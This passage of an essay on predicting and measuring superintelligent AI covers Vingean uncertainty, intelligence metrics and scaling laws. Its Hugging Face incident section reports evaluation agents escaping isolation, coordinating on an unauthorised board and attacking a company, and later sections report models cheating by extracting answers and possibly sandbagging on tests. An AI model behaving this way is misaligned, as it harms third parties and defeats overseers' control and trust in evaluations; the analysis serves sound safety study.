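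Some large-scale questions may still be hard. In Rule 146, the easy question is rather dull because the answer is nearly always no. "Will this system's actions hurt anyone?" is a large-scale question about an AI, but nobody has shown that it is easy. Such questions may or may not be answerable when the details are irreducible.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

"Who will win this chess game?" is also a coarse question. Arbital calls it "Vingean uncertainty" when we are less sure of a smarter agent's actions than of their outcome.

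Yudkowsky illustrated this with a thought experiment in which the opponent is Kasparov, and Arbital retells it with Deep Blue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an amateur playing against it writes down a probability for every move it could make. RandomBlue is an imaginary player that picks its moves at random using those probabilities, so in any given position the amateur's predictions for the two players' moves are identical. Yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue easily. RandomBlue has no chess knowledge beyond hers, and it plays worse than she does because she always makes the best move she can see, while RandomBlue makes it only some of the time.

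The same beliefs about each move can lead to opposite beliefs about the winner. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, only one of which avoids defeat, and the amateur has no idea which, so she gives each a probability of 5%. If Deep Blue is good enough, it finds the right move every time. RandomBlue finds it one time in 20 and gets through three such positions in a row only once in 8,000 attempts.

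The amateur's 5% reflects her ignorance about which move is good. Deep Blue's choice, unlike RandomBlue's, depends on which move is good. The two players therefore have the same probability distribution over moves, but different joint distributions over moves and their quality. If the amateur had unlimited computing power, she could work out Deep Blue's move and give it a probability of 100%. RandomBlue would then make that move too, and the players would no longer differ.

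The same reasoning explains why a surprising move is bad news for the opponent when Deep Blue plays it and good news when RandomBlue does. Suppose the obvious move would give the machine a 60% chance of winning. Another move looks like a blunder that would lower the chance to 20%, but the amateur thinks there is a 2% chance that it sets up a trick that would raise it to 95%. Deep Blue would play this move only if the trick were there, so she thinks there is a 2% chance that Deep Blue will play it.

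If Deep Blue plays the move, she should conclude that the trick exists and that the machine's chance of winning is 95%. If RandomBlue plays it, she learns nothing about the trick, so the chance of winning is 0.02 × 95% + 0.98 × 20%, or about 21.5%, before allowing for its later mistakes.

We can also compare how uncertain the amateur is about the moves and about the result. Uncertainty in bits is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all the possibilities, where *p* is the probability of each. With 20 equally likely moves, the uncertainty is log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, a little more than the answers to four yes-or-no questions. If Deep Blue makes 40 moves and has 20 equally likely options each time, her uncertainty about its moves is about 173 bits.

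The Elo rating system can predict the result of a game from the players' strength, which it estimates from their past games. The expected score of a player rated *D* points below an opponent is 1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players each have an expected score of 0.5. A player rated 400 points lower has an expected score of 1/11, or about 0.09. If the gap is 2,000 points, roughly that between a beginner and Kasparov at his best, the weaker player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10⁵), or about 0.00001. If we ignore draws, that leaves only about 0.0002 bits of uncertainty about who will win.

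The last figure shouldn't be taken too literally. Nobody has tested the formula across such a large skill gap by having a beginner play a champion 100,000 times, and at those odds an upset would probably have a cause outside the game, such as a power cut. But the contrast is so large that the exact number hardly matters.

RandomBlue also shows a problem with Yampolskiy's proposal to measure unpredictability by how much an agent surprises us. His rule of thumb is that surprise grows with the gap in intelligence between the agent and the person predicting it. If we consider 20 moves equally likely, each move by either player surprises us by about 4.3 bits. If we counted only surprise about the moves, we would have to conclude that RandomBlue was as intelligent as Deep Blue.

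### What chess provides that the world may not

The chess example depends on several assumptions that are easy to overlook in chess. *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) illustrates some of them with a less artificial case, in which a friend drives you to the airport in a city you don't know. You can't predict a single turn, but you can predict that you will arrive if you know that your friend wants you to catch the flight, plans well enough to get you there, and knows the city.

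One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that there is nothing strange about predicting a result without predicting the actions that lead to it. With a thermostat, we can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on. The reader was right that the system doesn't need great intelligence. Any system that keeps correcting for disturbances can make its result more predictable than its actions.

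If we know an agent's goal and its competence, we can predict something about the result it steers towards, but perhaps very little about the other things its actions change, including many effects on people. The thermostat keeps the temperature steady by burning more fuel when the weather is cold, so the owner can predict the temperature but not the gas bill. The passenger can predict that the car will reach the airport but not which streets it will use, and the choice of streets affects the people crossing them.

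Deep Blue's goal was also unusually well known, because its programmers wrote it into the program. Today's developers mostly train AI systems instead. They know what they rewarded, but a system may have learned to pursue something a little different, and inferring its goal from its behaviour is a separate problem. Arbital argues that we could infer something even without knowing the goal. If we found an alien machine with superconducting cables, we could guess that they carried power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue similar intermediate ones.

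Chess also has a clear criterion of success, since the rules define which positions are wins. Proving a theorem in a proof assistant has one too, and we might confidently predict that a strong system will find a proof without any idea what the proof will be. At the other extreme, Yampolskiy gives the example of a system whose goal is to "make the world better." If people can't agree on whether such a system has succeeded, they learn almost nothing from a prediction that it will succeed.

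Chess has fixed rules. Deep Blue could only beat Kasparov by making legal moves, and none of those moves could hurt a spectator. Outside games, a capable agent may succeed by strategies that nobody imagined in advance. Alignment researchers call this cognitive uncontainability. Yampolskiy writes that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world and that the great majority are unsafe. He gives no argument for "the great majority", but even a few unsafe paths would be a problem if we couldn't tell whether a system was going to take one.

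Finally, the Elo formula needs ratings, which are calculated from past games. We can be confident about Kasparov because he has a long record against known opponents. We have no such record for a superintelligence, which would also face tasks that no one has attempted. It might be far better than us at a task and still fail because the task was harder than anybody realised.

### Trusting an agent without checking its moves

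Some researchers have tried to say more exactly when it is reasonable to trust a smarter agent. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, describes what he calls "Vingean agency". If Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more, he expects her plan to serve her goals at least as well as the best plan he can think of. If Alice is looking for cheese and turns left, Bob concludes that there is probably cheese on the left.

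Bob has little need to track Alice's beliefs separately from his own, since he doesn't think she is mistaken about anything. If he became smarter than Alice, he could predict her actions directly and would no longer need to treat her as a goal-seeking force, so on this account Vingean agency depends partly on the observer.

Work on "tiling agents" deals with an AI that designs its own successor. The successor may be smarter, so the first AI has to approve the design without knowing what the successor will do. It tries to prove that, for every action *b*, if the successor takes *b*, then *b* achieves the goal. The successor's actions appear only, in Arbital's words, "inside of quantifiers", which are phrases like "for every".

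A natural design is a successor that acts only after proving that its action will achieve the goal. To trust it, the first AI must prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem rules this out if both reason from the same axioms, because a consistent system of this kind can prove "if I can prove *X*, then *X* is true" only for statements *X* that it can already prove. The first AI could trust a successor with weaker axioms, but then the axioms would get weaker with each generation. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in 2013 and explored partial ways around it. So it is hard to prove that we should trust the result, even when the goal is stated exactly and we can inspect the design.

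### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is a useful test of these ideas, though the agents were far from superintelligent. OpenAI was measuring several models' hacking ability with a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a weakness in a piece of software and prove it by retrieving hidden data, known as a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

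Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that roughly 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

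OpenAI's developers knew, at least roughly, what the agents were after, because training had rewarded success at tasks. OpenAI's technical report describes reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in an unintended way, as a long-standing problem. It calls the attack on Hugging Face an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the evaluation. The agents were not aiming to harm Hugging Face, so knowing that they sought high scores would not have been enough to predict the harm.

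More surprisingly, the agents' goal was a poor predictor even of what they would achieve for themselves. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of them had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. They believed that the scorer would also check how they had found it, so they kept working on an attack for days. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

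Someone who reasoned about these agents as we reason about Deep Blue would have expected them to take an efficient route to a high score. One was available, but they didn't recognise it. In Demski's terms, Bob knew something that Alice didn't. To predict the agents' behaviour, the developers would have needed to know the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer as well as their goal, and it is hard to know in advance which mistakes a system will make. A superintelligence might make fewer such mistakes, so its results might be easier to predict than those of the agents in July.

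The agents' goals were less stable than they looked, and the reasonable first guess that each agent wanted a high score for itself didn't describe all of them. Wijk and colleagues found agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, often when they believed they had already spoiled their own chances. OpenAI lists agents adopting goals from one another among the four patterns that contributed to the incident. Many agents also recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment and joined in anyway.

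Even with hindsight, people have disagreed about the motive for the attack. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded in August that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked, and that stealing answers mattered less. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, still describes the models as trying to find or steal solutions. In all three accounts, the agents wanted to pass the evaluation, but the accounts differ about what the agents hoped to get from the attack. Wijk and colleagues had over a thousand transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, but they relied heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts, and they warn that those systems were often unreliable.

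OpenAI blames the attack on a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" involving impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents, but some coarse patterns were quite strong. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that reasoned for longer were also more likely to join the board. A developer who had looked for these patterns earlier might have predicted that long runs on unsolvable tasks would lead to trouble, without predicting that Hugging Face would be the target.

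OpenAI also had more direct warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. An internal team had seen an agent use a message board and reach the internet without permission in late May. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. At least part of the failure, then, happened because people in the company didn't put together the evidence they had, not because a superior mind is hard to predict.

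The incident also shows two problems with predicting a system's behavior by running a copy of it. OpenAI was running these models to find out what they could do, and the test itself caused the harm. The test was also a poor guide to normal use, because OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards. OpenAI later found that the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure in the same kind of evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses.

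## Measuring intelligence by what it achieves

A chess player's Elo rating estimates their ability from the results of past games. Several researchers have tried to do the same for minds in general, and each attempt relies on assumptions that don't come from the record of what the mind did.

### Success in every environment

Psychologists have defined intelligence in many ways. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter looked for what the definitions share, and concluded in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula:

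Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its "universal intelligence". The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and that never gives a total reward above 1. In each environment, the agent acts, observes the results and collects rewards. *V*(π, μ) is its expected total reward. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

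Suppose there were only three environments: two simple puzzles with descriptions of 1 and 2 bits, and chess with a description of 10 bits. (Real descriptions would be far longer.) Their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/1,024. If Deep Blue earned the full reward of 1 at chess and nothing on the puzzles, it would score about 0.001. A crude learning program that earned 0.6 on each puzzle and nothing at chess would score 0.45. Legg and Hutter approve of this kind of ranking because they consider Deep Blue too narrow to have general intelligence.

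The formula does not measure what happens inside the agent. Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and planning, and they allow that it could also come from capacities that humans lack. They add that if an agent had no goal, its intelligence would be unobservable. Their view fits the mildest reading of "known only through its effects", which is that we judge all minds by what they do. The effects that count are rewards in any environment, whether or not people are involved.

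A single success is weak evidence of intelligence. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who points to a row of $10 notes one by one and hands each over if the player answers yes. A sensible player soon answers yes every time. In the 13th round, without warning, the questioner shoots anyone who says yes, and a less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. The sensible player still made the more intelligent choice, but we can see this only by looking at how such choices turn out on average.

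Legg and Hutter justify the weights with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification. Simple explanations may be more likely to be true, but it doesn't obviously follow that success in simple worlds should make up most of intelligence. Most of us would rather know whether a system can cure a disease than whether it can work out that it should alternate between two buttons.

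The weights also depend on which programming language we use to write the descriptions. In a language with a one-bit command for chess, Deep Blue would score 0.5 in the example and could easily outscore the learning program. Legg and Hutter answer that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits to a description, and that this number is small for reasonable languages. But someone has to decide which languages are reasonable, and Hibbard (2008) shows that the measure is biased unless the choice of language is restricted in some way.

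Nobody can calculate the score, because no program can find *K* for every environment. Legg and Hutter offer it as a definition, not a test. A test could only try the agent in a sample of environments.

### Optimisation power

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* defines a measure that can be applied to a single result. We rank all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and find the share that are at least as good as the one it got. The agent's optimisation power in bits is −log₂ of that share.

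Twenty on/off switches have 1,048,576 possible settings. An agent that brings about its one favourite setting has achieved a one-in-1,048,576 outcome, which is 20 bits. If the agent cares only about the first ten switches, 1,024 settings are equally good, and the same result counts as only 10 bits. So we need to know what the agent wants before we can say how well it did.

We also need a baseline. If the switches would have ended up in the favourite setting half the time without any help, finding them there counts as only one bit of optimisation. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, which compares several proposals of this kind, treats the baseline as an assumption, which can be what we expect if the agent does nothing or what we expect from some default action. We can check the baseline for switches, but the baseline for a superintelligence would be the history of the world without it, which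 nobody will ever observe.

One early reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked what separates optimisation power from wealth and power, since rich people also bring about unlikely things that they want. Yudkowsky replied that he defines intelligence as *efficient* optimisation across domains, not as bits in any one domain, so we would have to consider the resources an agent used and its record on many kinds of problem. Luck can also produce a high score. Someone who wins a lottery at odds of one in 14 million has achieved nearly 24 bits, more than the agent with the switches.

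Another reader pointed out that good results can be evidence against a powerful mind. Suppose we know that any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits. Then a 10-bit result suggests that no optimiser was at work, even though chance would produce a result that good only once in 1,024 tries. Similarly, a modest rise in the number of successful drugs would be weak evidence that a superintelligence had been trying to cure disease.

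### One behaviour, many goals

Both measures need a goal. Legg and Hutter supply one through the rewards, while Yudkowsky suggests inferring the agent's preferences. He would credit a system with preferences only if this shortens our description of what it does and will do. For example, some mind might have wanted the exact random-looking string that we get from 30 coin flips, but describing that wish takes as long as describing the string, so assuming it doesn't shorten the description.

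Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this approach has limits. They divide an agent into a reward function *R*, which is what it wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into actions and contains all of the agent's skill and biases. Together they produce the agent's behaviour, *p*(*R*) = π. The paper asks whether someone who knew π completely, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise, could work out *p* and *R*.

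A father who loses every game of chess to his daughter may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and doing it well. We would rate his skill very differently in the two cases, even though the moves are the same. If we then see him beat everyone at the local club, most of us will decide that he loses to his daughter on purpose. But his record also fits a man who wants to lose every game and is bad at losing to anyone except his daughter. We dismiss this explanation because it is absurd, although no game contradicts it.

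Armstrong and Mindermann show that this always happens. For any behaviour and any goal, there is a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the goal is. Such explanations are very simple, even though we would normally rule them out as contrived. The father might want nothing and make those moves regardless. He might want, at each moment, to make exactly the move he makes. Or he might want to avoid every move he makes and always choose the worst option by that standard. Each of these explanations takes only a few more bits to describe than his behaviour alone.

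Simplicity can't even distinguish a goal from its opposite. If −*p* is the planner that treats every goal as its reverse, then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*), and the two minus signs barely lengthen the description. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proof, that the explanation people would accept is more complex than the trivial ones, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision.

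People often agree about what others want and where others are being irrational, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a few would be enough. One might be that agents usually do somewhat better than chance at getting what they want. This seems safe to assume about humans, who have a common biology and can recall their own motives, but it is less safe for a machine whose aims may be unlike ours.

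The proof also concerns only behaviour. Developers know how they trained a system and can look inside it, and the proof does not rule out learning about its goals that way. A forecaster who knew the whole of π would not need the goals, because every compatible explanation predicts the same actions. But we only ever see a small part of π, and we usually guess the rest from what we think the agent wants.

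Ability is easier to establish than goals in one respect. If the father beats a grandmaster without help, he can play well enough to beat one, whatever he was hoping for. Success therefore shows a minimum level of ability, provided that it wasn't due to luck or cheating. An agent that fails may be more able than its result suggests, because it may not have tried, and an AI system that recognises a test might have a reason not to try.

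### Ability as a latent variable

People who design tests set the goal themselves and assume that whoever takes the test is trying. They then treat ability as a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes but that they estimate from the answers it is supposed to cause. The usual method is item response theory, which psychologists developed for examinations. In its common form, the chance of a correct answer is

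*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where θ is the ability of the person or system, *b* is the difficulty of the question and *a* is the slope, which controls how quickly the chance rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. With a slope of 1, it is 73% for someone one unit above the difficulty and 88% for someone two units above. The Elo formula is the same curve with an opponent in place of the question. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) describes a version with one more number, for the chance of guessing correctly.

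Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, applies this model to AI systems and benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores from 179 AI systems on 38 benchmarks, though no system had taken every test. It estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the scores. A benchmark counts as hard if systems that do well elsewhere do badly on it, and a system counts as capable if it does well on hard benchmarks. This is circular, but that does no harm as long as enough systems have taken enough of the same tests.

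The result is now the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two benchmarks on it, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty but different slopes. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model needs about 35 more points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar ability more sharply, but over a narrower range.

The scores don't determine the units of the ability scale, and *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), which proposes a test for machines beyond human level, describes the choice of scale for a latent factor as arbitrary. All the predictions would stay the same if we added 10 to every ability and every difficulty, or if we stretched the scale and flattened the slopes to match. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. A system that reached 300 would not be twice as capable as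 GPT-5, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10.

*Position* (2025) stresses that ability in such a model is a parameter that the chosen equations define, and is not the same as the share of correct answers. Fitting the model doesn't uncover something inside the machine. An index value summarises a pattern of successes and may predict further ones quite well, but it doesn't explain them.

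### When the test is too easy

Suppose two systems with abilities of 8 and 10 take a test of 100 questions, each with difficulty 2 and slope 1. The weaker system fails each question with probability 1/(1 + e⁶), so it should make about 0.25 errors on average, compared with about 0.03 for the stronger one. The weaker system gets a perfect score 78% of the time and the stronger one 97%. Both will probably score 100, in which case we learn almost nothing about which is better.

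On a test with difficulty 9, the same two systems would get clearly different scores, about 27 and 73 questions right. On a test with difficulty 16, both would probably score zero. A test gives useful information only about abilities near its difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the resulting trade-off. Designers can spread the questions over many difficulty levels, but then each level has few questions and the results are noisier.

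Asking more questions can help a test that is too easy distinguish between two systems, but only if the answer key is nearly perfect. With 10,000 questions of difficulty 2, we could expect 25 errors from one system and 3 from the other. If one answer in 100 in the key is wrong, each system also loses about 100 points for correct answers, and the difference of 22 is much harder to find.

Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* says that benchmarks usually saturate in one to three years. An index that combines many benchmarks can last longer, because new tests can measure the strongest models when the old ones no longer can. But it still needs some tests that are neither too easy nor too hard for each model. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. A superintelligence that scored above 90% on everything would therefore get no index value until somebody wrote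 harder tests. Those tests would require problems that people can't solve but whose solutions they can check, and such problems may be hard to find outside fields like mathematics and programming.

### Measuring ability in hours

An index value of 150 means little to most people, so METR measures ability by the length of the tasks that a system can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a logistic curve to the agent's chance of success, using the logarithm of the human time as the measure of difficulty. The 50% task horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

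METR once published a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025. Two points are enough to recover the whole curve. The log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), are 0 at 289 minutes and ln 4, or 1.386, at 27 minutes. They change steadily with the logarithm of the time, so for a one-hour task they are

1.386 × ln(289/60)/ln(289/27) ≈ 0.92

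which corresponds to a success rate of about 71%. The same curve reaches 99% only for tasks of about seven seconds. Nobody should believe that last figure, which lies far outside what the two points can support, but a horizon of nearly five hours clearly doesn't mean that the model was reliable for five hours. METR has since enlarged its set of tasks and corrected an error in its fit, so its current estimates differ from this pair.

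METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects several common misunderstandings. The hours measure how long a task takes a human, and the AI is typically several times faster. The humans are skilled but new to the project, so someone who already knew it would often need less time. A 50% horizon also does not mean that the AI has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

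The assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time also looks doubtful. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without this assumption. It finds that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but that difficulty rises almost as METR assumes over the rest of the range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 71% figure above depends on the same assumption, so it is only approximate.

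METR's figures for how long tasks take people are uncertain too. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that the horizons would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3 if METR's timings were off by as much as individual people differ from one another. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raises the horizons by 28–47%. The horizons' doubling rate hardly changed in any of these checks, because an error that affects all models alike cancels out. METR's figures are therefore safer for comparing models than for deciding what one model can do in an afternoon.

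### Three measurements from 2026

In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger set as nearly saturated. In May, METR could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, so the true horizon could be longer. METR also added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

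A different problem came up in June, when METR (2026) caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

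All three numbers come from the same runs but measure different things, so no statistical method can choose between them. The low figure measures how often the model does what the task asks. The high figure is closer to how often it can get a result past METR's checks by any means. Stealing an answer doesn't show whether the model could have worked it out. METR considered none of the figures robust. It judged from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

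ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which a player has to discover the rules and the aim. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, which OpenAI released in September, scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another, called the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

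The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% on the adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", well above its best score on the standard harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW also admits that its early coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness.

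Both of Astra's scores are valid. If capability means what a system can do with the right tools, 99.9% is the better estimate, and people playing the games also remember their reasoning between moves. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies. With the adapter, the test is saturated. Astra's scores across all six reasoning settings range only from 96.7% to 99.9%, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard harness. The adapter results are still useful because ARC Prize also counts moves. At its highest setting, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

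### Is there one quantity to measure?

All these scales rank systems in a single order, but many people doubt that intelligence can be ranked this way. The dispute is older than AI. Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he attributed this to a general factor, *g*. Louis Thurstone proposed seven primary abilities instead, and J. P. Guilford eventually distinguished 150. Legg and Hutter favour a compromise in which *g* sits at the top of a hierarchy of more specialised abilities. They note that *g* is a statistical correlation, so it is compatible with many underlying abilities.

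That correlation comes from tests of humans, who have similar brains and mostly similar schooling. Machines need not show the same pattern. Deep Blue's skill at chess was no guide to its ability to hold a conversation. Today's general-purpose models do show something like a common factor, and Ho and colleagues could predict most benchmark scores fairly well from one number per model. But they say that one number cannot really capture a model's capabilities. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* now gives separate scores for fields such as mathematics and software engineering.

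When two systems have different strengths, their overall ranking depends on how we weight each ability. Suppose one system scores 9 in mathematics and 3 in biology, and another scores 5 in both. The first system wins 6 to 5 with equal weights, but loses 4.2 to 5 if biology counts for 80%. Rankings under Legg and Hutter's formula also depend on weights, which the formula sets according to the description length of each environment.

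The objection is much weaker if one system is better than another at everything, because it then scores higher however the fields are weighted. A superintelligence would, by definition, be better than us at almost everything. So we wouldn't need a single scale of intelligence to recognise one, but we would have to test it in a great many fields, and a very high average would not be enough.

Measuring intelligence by what it achieves is weak in the fields that are hardest to test. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data published by OpenAI and Google, that AI handles much shorter tasks in those companies' real research than its benchmark results imply. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR reviewed Anthropic's progress in autumn 2026 and warned that the company's own index covers tasks that are easy to check and might overstate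 the real improvement.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the length of tasks AI can complete is still growing exponentially. METR has also begun to test judgment, but when it asked models to design new evaluations for AI, its staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Both tests relied on human judgment for scoring, which would be a doubtful standard for a system with better judgment than ours.

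## What a system's design, training and internal workings reveal

The developer of an AI system can see much more than the outputs that a test shows. The developer has a file of the system's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, and can keep the training data and record every step of the computation. It can also run the system many times on the same input, change a few weights and run it again. Nobody can do this with an alien or another person. This access is the main objection to the claim that we could know a superintelligence only through its effects, since a superintelligence that people built would also begin as a file on somebody's computers.

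Nobody writes a system's weights by hand, and people who have the file can't understand the system just by reading a trillion numbers. The objection is therefore only as strong as the methods people have for interpreting the weights.

### Computing power, data and electricity

The simplest evidence is what went into the training. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. Scaling laws relate the loss to the size of the model and the amount of data and computation. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) credits the classical ones to Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022). Hoffmann's team used this formula:

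*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain however large *N* and *D* became, because nobody can fully predict what people will write next. The team's experiments gave *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Other researchers refitted the data and got different constants, so the figures below are only illustrative.

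A model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens should have a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. With ten times as many weights and ten times as much data, which takes about a hundred times the computation, the loss falls to about 1.81. This means the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives to the correct token rises from 14.4% to 16.3%.

Developers can fit such a curve to the losses of small models and predict the loss of a large one before training it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

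Outsiders can estimate the computation used in a training run from the electricity it consumes. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts for 100 days, with chips that manage 3 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations, some 440 times what the 70-billion-weight model needed. A company would find it hard to hide a power supply of that size, so outsiders can put a rough upper limit on a training run even if the company tells them nothing. They can't tell from the electricity how well the company used the computation.

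### When a particular skill will appear

People can't tell from a fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.81 whether a model will be able to debug a program or design a drug. The loss is an average over an enormous number of tokens, most of which have nothing to do with any one skill, so a model could acquire a dangerous ability, or fail to, with hardly any change in the average.

The way people score a task can also make progress look sudden. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and one mistake spoils the answer. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves about 1% of such problems. At 90% it solves 12%, at 95% it solves 36%, and at 99% it solves 82%. Someone who looked only at the final answers would see almost no progress and then a leap, even though accuracy on each step rose steadily. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that many people saw evidence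 against forecasting when researchers began to describe "emergent abilities", which seem absent in small models and abruptly present in larger ones. In the 20-step example, a forecaster who measured accuracy on each step could have predicted the leap.

Some sudden jumps in ability are not just a result of how tests are scored. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied small models with 14 million to 410 million weights, using ten versions of each size with different random starting points. It found that skills appear suddenly during training when a model learns to attend to the parts of the text that matter for the task. The paper also describes earlier work in which models of the same size either solved a task reliably or failed it entirely, depending on the starting point, and larger models succeeded more often. A forecaster might therefore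 be able to give the probability that a model of a certain size will have a skill, but not whether a particular model will have it.

Researchers disagree about how often scaling laws predict performance on particular tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined data from existing studies and concluded that "more often than not" no predictable law exists. Performance on some tasks got worse with scale or showed no trend. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), however, reported that in 130 experiments on models of up to 17 billion weights, a simple law predicted accuracy on twelve popular benchmarks directly from the amount of computation used in training.

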